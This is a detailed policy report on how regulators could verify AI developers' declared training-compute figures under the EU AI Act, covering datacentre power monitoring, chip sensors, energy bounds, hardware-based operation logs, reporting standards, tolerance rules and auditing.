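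The Commission's power to enter a developer's premises is even less certain. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes inspections of premises and interviews, but only for certain AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. For general-purpose models, it describes requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures. The Commission may therefore be able to demand a copy of a log but not inspect the machine that produced it.

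The Commission could fine a provider for a false compute figure without first proving that the model was above the threshold. Article 101 covers intentional and negligent conduct, and the fuller text on ai-act-law.eu includes supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This gives developers a good reason to answer carefully, but the Commission still has to discover that the figure is false.

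### Has a regulator tested a compute figure yet?

Mondaq reports that one set of the AI Office's first requests for information, from August 2026, covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, covered those summaries and copyright. Arab 48 reports that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and that the requests did not in themselves establish any infringement.

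Neither account mentions a question about training compute. The AI Office may have asked one, since the Commission hasn't named the recipients and a check on a company's figures would probably be confidential. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include compute. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case in which a regulator tested a declared figure against other evidence, so nobody outside the Commission can judge how well these methods work in practice.

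In April 2026, Ansari found that regulators had no independent technical way to check a declared figure, and this still appears to be true in the EU. The Commission's new powers let it ask for evidence, but the developer produces most of it, and in November the signatories of the open letter were still asking for the capacity to verify compute claims. It is less clear whether anything has changed in the United States or the United Kingdom since April.

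## Can compute be verified without trusting the developer?

A verifier that doesn't trust a developer's figures needs evidence that the developer can't fabricate. It could attach its own sensors to the data centre or to the chips' power cables, or require chips that keep records their owner can't change. As of December 2026, neither approach can produce a trustworthy count of the operations in a training run. In early tests, researchers have recognised training from sensor readings with few errors, and an energy meter can give a loose upper bound on the number of operations. Chip records could provide an actual count, but the secure hardware they require doesn't exist yet.

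Recognising that a particular site is training a model would be enough to enforce an agreement that bans large runs there, but enforcing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires measuring how much compute was used, which is much harder to do from outside.

### Why training has a rhythm

The chips in a large training run repeat the same cycle for weeks. They process a batch of text, which uses a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which uses less. Because the chips do this in sync, the whole building's power draw rises and falls roughly once a second.

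*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which power stays high for 55% to 80% of each cycle, then drops by about 30%. On a single A100, the cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to exchange results with.

Inference, or answering users' questions, has no such steady cycle. Requests arrive at random, and the software keeps changing which ones it processes together, so power use fluctuates at many frequencies at once.

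An engineer can separate the two with a spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation happens at each frequency. Training produces a narrow peak, but the peak moves because an overheating chip or a congested network can change the length of a training step for seconds to hours at a time. A test that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore miss an ordinary training run.

### A power meter for the whole building

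Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that follows the peak as it moves. It divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates the spectrum of each. It then looks for a path from piece to piece that stays on strong peaks without jumping far between frequencies. If the best path scores high enough, the readings contain a persistent rhythm.

The researchers tested this on simulated power readings. In half of the simulations, one large training run used 90% of the datacentre's peak power. In the other half, inference replaced the large run. Some small training jobs ran in the background in both halves. With false alarms set at 1% of the readings without the large run, the detector found every large run when the rhythm was steady and 96% when it drifted most. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% once the rhythm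 drifted moderately.

The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking readings would need about 3.4 readings a second instead of two. An ordinary billing meter, which records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, would be far too slow.

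At a 1% false-alarm rate, a building without a large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers also ran a stricter test that combined a whole day's results, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. These results supply the false-alarm rate that Ansari found missing in April, but only for a simulated datacentre.

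The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a simulation. Datacentre companies keep their power measurements private, so the researchers based the training part of the simulation on published descriptions. They designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. A real datacentre's power use could fluctuate in ways the simulation leaves out.

Regular rhythms can also come from sources other than training. Running a model over a large collection of stored documents may produce similar cycles, and the A100's power controller oscillates about once every two to three seconds under a varying load. A verifier would need to learn each building's normal rhythms before treating an alarm as evidence of training.

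The largest runs may also be too slow for the detector, which currently searches from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16 million tokens per step, 16,384 H100s at 41% utilisation would take about six seconds per step, or roughly 0.17 cycles per second. A verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would then have to analyse longer pieces of the recording.

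### Sensors on individual chips

Measurements on single chips have the advantage of coming from real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 non-AI programs. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had no earlier examples of.

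The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step. During the update, the chip mostly moves data through memory, so its power draw drops briefly in a recognisable way. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but using only one in 256 of them made little difference, so a slower and cheaper instrument should also work.

Instead of installing probes, a verifier could use the power, temperature and activity readings that chips already report. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU with readings taken once a second. This method is cheap and works on existing chips, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so a verifier can't be sure they are genuine.

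Both studies used examples of training to teach the software what to look for. Kimpson tested a different approach, in which the verifier records only the permitted work and raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to guess in advance what forbidden work will look like.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a model with 168 million parameters. The test day's recordings included 188 usable episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor found all of them, typically within three seconds, but Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began when the alarm was already on.

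The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of which was idle time. At that rate, separate monitors on 4,096 chips would raise about 465 false alarms an hour. A verifier would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before acting, and nobody has yet shown how well that works.

The approach depends on a sound reference recording of permitted work. The software uses one part of the recording to learn what permitted work looks like and another to decide how unusual a reading must be to set off the alarm. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake immediately.

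Leaving idle time out of the first part but not the second was a smaller omission that did more damage, because the software treated idling's level of strangeness as normal and set the alarm threshold far too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, yet it appeared to be working perfectly because it raised no alarms during the declared work.

A verifier can test whether the monitor works by running known training on the chip. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of such training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes this test could still miss training that more closely resembles the permitted work. The verifier also has to supervise the reference recording of permitted work and spread it over several days. When Kimpson used a recording of a few minutes from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

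Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs. It also reacted to a run that discarded every parameter update and so trained nothing.

Deliberate disguise can lower detection, in some tests to less than half of the training recordings.

### What a sensor adds to the calculation

Any of these sensors that shows when training started and stopped gives an independent figure for L, the running time in the hardware formula C = N × L × H × U, but none of them counts operations.

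Suppose a verifier knows that a building contains 4,096 H100s and that its power meter recorded a pattern consistent with training for 56 days. At the chips' peak speed in a dense 16-bit format, the run could have used at most 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If the chips achieved 45% utilisation, the total was 8.8 × 10^24, which is below it. The verifier can't tell from the meter which side of the threshold the model is on, because the utilisation figure still comes from the developer.

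An independent measurement of running time would still expose some false reports, even when the developer's figures agree with each other. If a developer had cut its reported hours, tokens and electricity by a quarter, a sensor would show that the run lasted a third longer than reported. The sensor would not expose a false utilisation figure. Kimpson and colleagues say that determining the size of a run would require knowing its total energy use.

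### How tightly does energy limit the operations?

Every operation takes some energy, so readings from a trusted meter put an upper limit on how many operations a chip can have performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured matrix multiplication on an A100 and found that the energy per operation varied, which makes the limit less precise.

| What changes | Effect on the energy per operation |
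|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 times |
| The values being multiplied | 1.9 times |
| Where on the chip the data is stored | 1.04 times |
| Clock speed | About 1.5 times (assumed, not measured) |

Number format affects the energy of each operation most, since multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry. Clock speed affects it only because the voltage rises with clock speed, and the energy grows with the square of the voltage. The researchers couldn't control the clock on their system, so they assumed the voltage varies by 10% in either direction, which means the energy could vary by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

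Altogether, the measured energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Within the 16-bit format alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. If a group of A100s used 4 gigawatt-hours, or 1.44 × 10^13 joules, entirely for multiplying matrices, then

Operations = energy used ÷ energy per operation

gives between 6.6 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 for 16-bit arithmetic. If the verifier doesn't know the format, the range is 7.4 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^25. Both ranges include the EU threshold. Real training would widen them further, because chips also use power while they wait.

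**How much could remain undeclared?** The researchers then asked a slightly different question. If a developer declares some work and the verifier accepts that this work took place, how much additional work could the measured energy also explain? Their formula is

Undeclared operations ≤ (D × spread + uncertainty in other energy use) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

where D is the number of declared operations and the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest energy that one of them could take. The other energy use is what the chip needs even when it does no arithmetic. The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

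The researchers express the result as a share of the chip's peak performance in the declared format. For declared 16-bit work, the upper limit is 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the undeclared work might use an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. This limit combines several worst cases that may never occur together. In a test, the researchers added undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain.

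A thousand A100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year. If each behaved like the one in the study, energy readings alone could fail to reveal at least 4 × 10^24 undeclared operations, and possibly more than an entire training run at the EU threshold. This is only an illustration, because the researchers have not extended their formula to clusters.

The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more. Each row below adds a condition to the ones above it.

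| What the verifier also knows | Upper limit on undeclared work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes on the verifier's own chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work needs as much energy per operation as the real model layers in the test | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, never cold and idle | 0.059 |

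At 0.059, the same thousand A100s could hide only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the check would be accurate enough for most purposes. But the second row requires a trustworthy reading of the clock speed, which nobody can currently get from outside the chip. Without it, repeating the work hardly helps, and the limit stays near 1. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the chips might pick up the clock, but they haven't tested one.

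Even a perfect meter would measure the energy used for every operation the chips execute, including the recomputation that the European Commission excludes. The method also assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier has to establish in some other way. The measurements came from the A100's built-in energy counter, and such sensors can be wrong by about 5%.

### Repeating part of the training

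A verifier could establish what work took place by repeating some of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that each AI chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory, as a fingerprint of the training it was doing at the time.

The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which includes the data, the settings and copies of the model from various stages. When an inspector finds a snapshot of a model's parameters on a chip, the developer has to provide the transcript that explains it. The two sides then check that training according to this transcript produces those parameters, and that no other valid transcript could have.

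The inspector can examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 3,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips took part in an undeclared run and each kept a usable snapshot, a random sample of 150 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspector needs a complete list of the chips, because the sample can't include any that are missing from the list. Shavit therefore wants governments to track AI chips from the factory onwards.

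Repeating a small part of the training could be affordable. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, repeating one thousandth would take about 130 A100s running for a week at 40% utilisation. The verifier would also have to find chips that both it and the developer trust.

With a verified transcript, the verifier would know the model's design and the amount of data, and could calculate training compute as the developer would. Shavit lists total training compute among the properties a verifier could determine.

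The transcript shows which text the model trained on, but not necessarily how much computation went into writing that text. The verifier would have to trace that computation separately, through the snapshots and transcripts of the model that wrote the text.

Shavit presents the proposal as a design with open problems. It relies on firmware, the basic software built into a chip, that the owner can't change. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and adding them later may be impossible.

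### A running count that travels with the data

Chips could also count their operations as they perform them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to do this across a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne would add a small processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, and outsiders could inspect its design.

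The count would work as follows.

1. The operator switches the chip off and on to clear its memory. The processor creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. As the chip computes, the processor increases the count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its log, which lists the session number and latest count of every chip that has contributed to the data.
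4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs contain the same session, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries record 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

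Each entry needs 28 bytes, 16 for the session number and 12 for the count. A log with a million sources therefore takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that chips in a cluster exchange.

When the finished model leaves the cluster, the processor can issue a certificate containing the log and a digital signature. The signature lets a verifier confirm that the log came from a genuine processor and that nobody has changed it since. Because the log entries remain separate, the verifier can combine certificates from several stages of training without counting shared work twice.

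Data from outside the cluster needs its own record. Otherwise, a developer could bring in the results of earlier computation without counting the compute that produced them. The processor records a digital fingerprint of the data, and an auditor can later confirm that they inspected it and found that people, not a model, produced it.

Petrie and Aarne assume that each processor can get a correct count of operations from its own chip. They suggest using the chip's performance counters, reading the programs it runs, or estimating the count from its power use. Today's counters aren't secure, however, and a power-based estimate would have the large uncertainty found on the A100. The proposal offers a convincing way to combine counts from many chips, but leaves the accuracy of each count to future work.

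The log's total would differ from the legal total because the log includes all computation that could have influenced the result, some of which the law excludes. If the invented project ran entirely on such chips, the log would add 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP for training the teacher model, 0.8 × 10^24 for recomputation and 0.1 × 10^24 for training the reward model. The total would be 1.83 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 1.14 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules. Failed branches could add more if they ran on the same chips without a restart. To get the legal figure, the verifier would have to subtract the excluded work, and would probably depend on the developer to explain what each session was for.

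A more detailed log could reduce that dependence. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare every block of operations, and that the processor recalculate a random part of each result to check it. They estimate that the log would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip. A run using 100,000 chips for 100 days would produce 8.6 million gigabytes, so the processors would have to analyse the records together during the run and keep only a summary.

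### What exists today

A verifier could buy the sensors now but would have little evidence of how they perform on a real training cluster. The chip-based methods are still at the design stage.

| Method | Does it count operations? | Tested so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a building | No, it shows when a training-like rhythm was present | In simulation | Tests at a real datacentre |
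| Current probe on a chip | No, it distinguishes training or undeclared work | On an H200, in two studies | Tests on many chips and large models |
| Total energy | It gives an upper limit | On A100s | A trusted clock reading and a method for clusters |
| Snapshots and re-training | Yes, through a verified design and data | As a design | Secure logging, training transcripts and a chip register |
| Signed operation log | Yes | As a design | A trusted count on each chip, a new processor and its enclosure |

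Ansari classifies on-chip operation counting as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. But engineers built them to find faults, and anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's measurements don't yet exist.

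The main obstacle is the time needed to design the security, test it against skilled attackers and replace existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Space on the chip is less of a problem, since one proposal Ansari describes would spread 10,000 small security blocks across an H100 and take up less than 1% of its area.

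Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chip maker starts work to when chips with built-in counting replace older ones in the most advanced AI development. A start in January 2027 would put that between late 2030 and late 2034. A firmware update or an added component might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. They estimate that a major research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their goal in 2025 was large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach.

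Old chips will make the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP especially hard to verify. About 2,900 H100s can reach it in 100 days, and developers already own far more than that. Even if every new chip recorded its computation perfectly from 2030 onwards, a developer could still train a model above the threshold on older chips. Chip records would be more useful for much higher thresholds, which a developer could reach only with a very large number of recent chips.

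Before using any of these methods, governments would also have to agree on who installs and guards the sensors, which work a site may do, how an operator can contest an alarm, and who may change the counting software. In the EU, the Commission's current powers may not extend to training clusters.

### Confidentiality, access and reliance on chip makers

A building meter that takes two readings a second would reveal when a developer trains and how long its training steps take. A fast probe on a chip could reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover the design and even the parameters of AI models. A developer could reasonably refuse such a probe unless the verifier could show that the recordings would never leave the site. A much lower reading rate worked nearly as well for recognising training, so the verifier should record no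 faster than it needs to.

The chip-based proposals are designed to protect secrets. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would work with digital fingerprints of the snapshots and transcripts instead of the originals. Repeating the training still requires the real data and parameters, so it would have to run on a system that both sides trust. Petrie and Aarne's certificate contains only session numbers, counts and fingerprints of outside data, but it does reveal how many chips took part.

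Sensors require regular access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor their probe on site continuously. Kimpson's approach also requires the operator to declare all its work in advance and let the verifier record it. That is manageable for one model on one chip, but a company that runs many models and updates them often would have to keep repeating the recordings. Kimpson didn't test how quickly the effort would grow.

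Modifying the chips would also cost money. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that adding 1–2% to the cost of a datacentre would normally be a significant burden, or about 5% if regulation required the equipment. They don't estimate what their processor would cost per chip.

A verifier that relies on chip records has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a regulator can't add a secure counter without the manufacturer's help. Chip designs are usually secret, so auditors can't easily confirm that the counter works as described. A separate component from another company would reduce this dependence, but it would be less secure than one built into the chip, and installing it at scale would still require chip makers or datacentre operators to cooperate.

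Governments may also worry that a foreign manufacturer could use the same hardware to spy on their chips or disable them. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an open design that outsiders can inspect, with software updates that take effect only if several parties sign them. The enclosure would have to be able to disable the chip only if it must guarantee how the chip is used in the future, since checking a past training run only requires it to show whether someone has opened it.

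## What standards would make compute claims more reliable?

Regulators will depend on figures that developers calculate themselves until chips can keep trustworthy records. A reporting standard would prevent many honest errors and make false figures easier to detect, though it would not stop a developer who is determined to lie.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that there was no standardised way to measure training compute across different model designs and training methods. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry comment in the German parliament's lobby register, made the same point and warned that companies' figures might not be comparable. It asked the AI Office to support international work on a common method and, in the meantime, to accept robust estimates from companies that can explain them. As of December 2026, there still seems to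 be no agreed standard.

### What the standards bodies have done

In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026). The 17-page document covers what makes training efficient and how to improve it, but ISO's summary mentions no rule for counting operations. Another ISO/IEC project, *Machine learning (ML) model description framework*, went to a first ballot in November 2024 and would standardise what a model's documentation contains. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, also contributes to standards work, but its contributions are tests of risk and reliability.

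In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies. The Commission expected the first standards in 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. It requested them for high-risk AI systems, but relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

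The Commission could also set a binding method for measuring compute. Article 53(5) of the Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, lets it specify how developers measure and calculate what they document, so that the results are "comparable and verifiable". This covers training compute and energy use, which developers must document under Annex XI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power for compute yet.

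The Commission has made more progress on energy. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that it has consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, for which it wants data on computing resources, electricity and hardware. Enlit, an energy industry site, lists FLOP and number formats among the data to be collected. A common method for reporting those two items would be a large part of a compute standard.

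### What the EU's form leaves out

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form*. A developer that uses the form records its training compute to at least two significant figures. It also records the length of training, the chip-days for each type of chip, the total number of parameters and the size of the training data, and describes in its own words how it measured or estimated the compute.

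The developer may round the chip-days to one significant figure, which is too coarse to check a total near the threshold. If it reports 3 × 10^5 H100-days, the true number could be from 250,000 to 350,000. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, that is between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table compares the form with what a reporting standard would need, based on the errors that can move an estimate most.

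| What the developer should report | Error this prevents | Entry in the EU form |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, always as MFU | Busy time can more than double the result, and HFU can add a third | None |
| Dense peak for the number format used | The wrong peak doubles or quadruples the result | None |
| Chip-hours for each stage and type of chip | Simple averages can be 10% to 17% too high | Chip-days by type, but not by stage |
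| Active parameters and tokens processed in each stage | Total parameters can overstate a mixture-of-experts model tenfold, and dataset size omits repeated passes | Total parameters and dataset size |
| Each item of compute left out | One project's total can more than double under different rules | None |
| Uncertainty, with a confidence level | A 30% margin can mean a typical error or an outer limit | None |
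| Estimates from the chips and from the design | One total can hide a wrong input | One total |
| Raw logs, kept unchanged | Nobody can recalculate the figure later | None |

A careful developer could include most of this in its description of the method, but another could write only two sentences, and the AI Office would have to request the rest.

### A meter that needs a standard

Software can collect some of these inputs automatically. In *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*, Khodjaev describes the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter, a free tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It helps companies that fine-tune someone else's model work out whether the EU's one-third rule makes them a provider.

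The tool counts tokens and monitors the chips during training. At the end, it saves a file with an estimate from the model's design, an estimate from the chips, and the main inputs. The design estimate is

Operations = (4 × all parameters + 2 × trained parameters) × tokens

This is the formula in Annex 1 of the study by Erben and colleagues.

Saving the inputs automatically is good practice because nobody has to reconstruct them months later. But AWS's published examples contain errors that a standard should catch. AWS gives about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP for full fine-tuning of a model with 3.21 billion parameters on a million tokens, while the formula gives 1.9 × 10^16, a thousandth of that. A sample output file for the same model lists only 1.59 billion parameters, about half the actual number.

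The two estimates in that file differ by a factor of about 100. The chip estimate is meant as an upper bound and assumes 100% utilisation. Utilisation is usually 20% to 60%, so this assumption would explain a factor of five at most. The sample run processed only 2,150 tokens in about four minutes, so the chip may have been idle for most of that time.

The tool also applies the one-third rule inconsistently. If the original model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.7 × 10^25, but the tool's code uses 30%, which gives 1.5 × 10^25. The written instructions give 3.3 × 10^24, the Commission's substitute for when the original total is unknown.

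None of this matters for the small jobs in the examples, which use less than a millionth of the compute in any limit. For larger jobs, a standard could include test runs with agreed compute totals that every logging tool must reproduce. It would also have to settle details such as whether to count padding, the filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long. AWS's tool leaves padding out, although the chips process it.

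### A completed report

Annex 1 of the study by Erben and colleagues lists the records a developer should be ready to hand over. They cover the chips allocated to each stage, the utilisation, the training time, the estimation method with its assumptions, and the model's design, including which parameters are active. For the notification before training, the annex adds the number format, the dataset size, the expected hardware failure rate, and the shortest and longest planned duration.

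These lists would fill most of the gaps in the EU form, but they have no separate entries for excluded compute or the total's uncertainty. The following report adds both. It uses made-up chip records for the hypothetical project whose total was 11.4 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rules.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declared total | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Counting rules | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
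| Estimate from the design | 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Estimate from the chips | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Uncertainty | 8% either way with 95% confidence, so 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.23 × 10^25 |
| Chips | Nvidia H100 (SXM), 16-bit, dense peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | MFU, from chip activity counters, corrected for clock speed and recomputation |
| Left out (10^24 FLOP) | Training the teacher 6.0; failed branches 1.5; recomputation 0.8; training the reward model 0.1 |
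| Logs | Job scheduler, token counts and chip counters, kept for ten years after release |

The second part of the report gives the calculation for each stage. Both estimates are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Stage | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations per parameter and token | Estimate from design | H100-hours (millions) | Utilisation | Estimate from chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
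| Pre-training | 100 | 13.3 | 6 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 42% | 8.2 |
| Writing synthetic text | 200 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 20% | 2.1 |
| Teacher's predictions | 200 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Writing answers | 100 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Scoring answers | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 40% | 0.1 |
| Learning from answers | 100 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 35% | 0.3 |
| Safety training | 100 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 35% | 0.1 |
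| **Total** | | | | **11.4** | **9.78** | | **11.7** |

A regulator can recalculate every row. For pre-training, 5.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.42 gives 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Another authority can also use the list of exclusions to apply its own rules. To count the teacher model's training, for example, it would add 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, raising the total from 11.4 × 10^24 to 17.4 × 10^24.

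The utilisation in this report comes from counters on the chips, not from the token count, so comparing the chip-based and token-based compute estimates is a real check. The chip-based estimate is probably less accurate, but it can still reveal a wrong token count.

### How much of the log should a regulator see?

With one reading per chip per minute, a cluster of 100,000 chips would log 14 billion readings and about 4,800 hardware failures in 100 days, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead of individual readings.

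Storing the logs is much easier than reading them. At 100 bytes per reading, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. The developer could therefore submit averages for each stage and keep the raw logs for an inspector. Companies that sign the European Commission's code already agree to protect their documentation from unintended changes and to keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. The code doesn't mention raw logs, but the same period would suit them.

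The inspector would need only a small random sample. Suppose the developer left a tenth of its chip-days out of the report. If the inspector picks 44 chip-days at random from the logs and looks for each one in the report, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be missing. The developer might say that the chip was doing other work that day, so the inspector would also need the job records.

A developer could also edit the logs before the inspection. To make such edits detectable, it could send the AI Office a digital fingerprint of each day's logs during the run. The fingerprint doesn't disclose what the logs contain, but it stops matching if anyone changes them later. It can't prove that the original entries were true, which would take tamper-resistant hardware.

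### A fixed tolerance or the upper bound?

Any standard must allow for some error. Erben and colleagues point out that both methods only approximate the operations performed, because driver settings, compilers (which translate programs into chip instructions) and the chips' instruction sets all affect the count. The Commission allows a fixed margin of 30%. A stricter rule would require developers to use the upper end of their own estimated range, so a model would count as above the threshold unless its developer could show otherwise.

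Suppose the upper end is two standard deviations above the estimate, and errors are normally distributed.

| True total and spread of estimates | Treated as above 10^25, comparing the estimate | Treated as above 10^25, comparing the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25, 20% spread | 68% | 96% |
| 1.1 × 10^25, 5% spread | 97% | Almost always |
| 8 × 10^24, 20% spread | 11% | 70% |
| 8 × 10^24, 5% spread | Almost never | 0.3% |

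The upper-bound rule would catch nearly every model whose actual compute is above the threshold. It would also wrongly include most models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP whose developers keep poor records, but hardly any whose developers keep good ones. This gives developers a reason to measure carefully, which the fixed margin doesn't.

It also gives developers a reason to understate their uncertainty. A developer that claims a 5% error when its real error is 20% would avoid most of the effect, so someone would have to check the claimed range as well as the total. Imposing every systemic-risk duty on a company because its records are poor also seems harsh. A milder version would require only the full compute report when the upper end of the range exceeds the threshold, while the other duties would still depend on the best estimate.

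### Changing the rules without constant disruption

New training techniques can appear within a year, and Erben and colleagues think writing a rule for each one is impractical. They also warn that every fixed definition encourages developers to choose designs that keep the counted compute low. To avoid both problems, they propose a test based on a computation's role in training rather than the technique's name. A regulator could keep such a test stable and update only the list of examples.

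Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and announcing changes in advance, so that developers aren't surprised by a change during a training run, which typically takes two to six months. The same timetable would work for changes to the rules for counting compute. If each report also names the version of the rules it follows, readers won't mistake an old figure for an error after the rules change.

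Developers also disagree with the Commission about how often to update the report. Signatories of the code must update their documentation after relevant changes, including new versions of the same model. *Key concerns* asks for updates only when a modification is large enough to create a distinct model. The Frontier Model Forum would go further and have developers report only the best variant of each model every six months. But a model just below the threshold can cross it with a little extra training, and the best variant isn't necessarily the one with the most compute. A rule tied to total training compute, such as a new report after every 5% increase, would avoid paperwork for minor changes without missing a model that crosses the threshold.

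### Who gets to see the figure?

*Key concerns* calls training compute potentially "highly sensitive information". The *Model Documentation Form* limits disclosure by giving each reader a different level of detail. The AI Office can request the total to two significant figures, while national authorities can get only its order of magnitude. Companies that build on the model receive neither. Officials who receive the figures must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

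An order of magnitude is too imprecise to show whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could report 10^24 by dropping the leading digit or 10^25 by rounding to the nearest power of ten.

*Key concerns* points out that withholding the total from companies that modify the model also makes the one-third rule hard to apply. A company could instead submit the compute used for its modification to the AI Office, which would tell it only whether that exceeds a third of the compute used to train the original model.

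### Who could vouch for it?

The simplest form of attestation is a signed statement by a senior manager that the report is complete. This makes one person responsible for asking where the numbers came from, though it adds no evidence. A cloud company could confirm the chip-hours, but usually not the utilisation or the number of training tokens.

An independent auditor with access to the logs could recalculate both estimates, inspect a sample of chip-days, compare the exclusions with the rules and judge whether the stated uncertainty is realistic. The developer would only have to give the regulator the auditor's conclusion, not its raw data. But without a standard to audit against, the auditor could confirm the developer's arithmetic but not whether the developer should have used MFU instead of HFU.

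Several American initiatives could make such auditors easier to find. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, California's plans include a registry of auditors, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 involves outside auditors. It is unclear whether any of them covers compute figures. An auditor reviewing a company's safety practices could easily accept its compute total without checking it.

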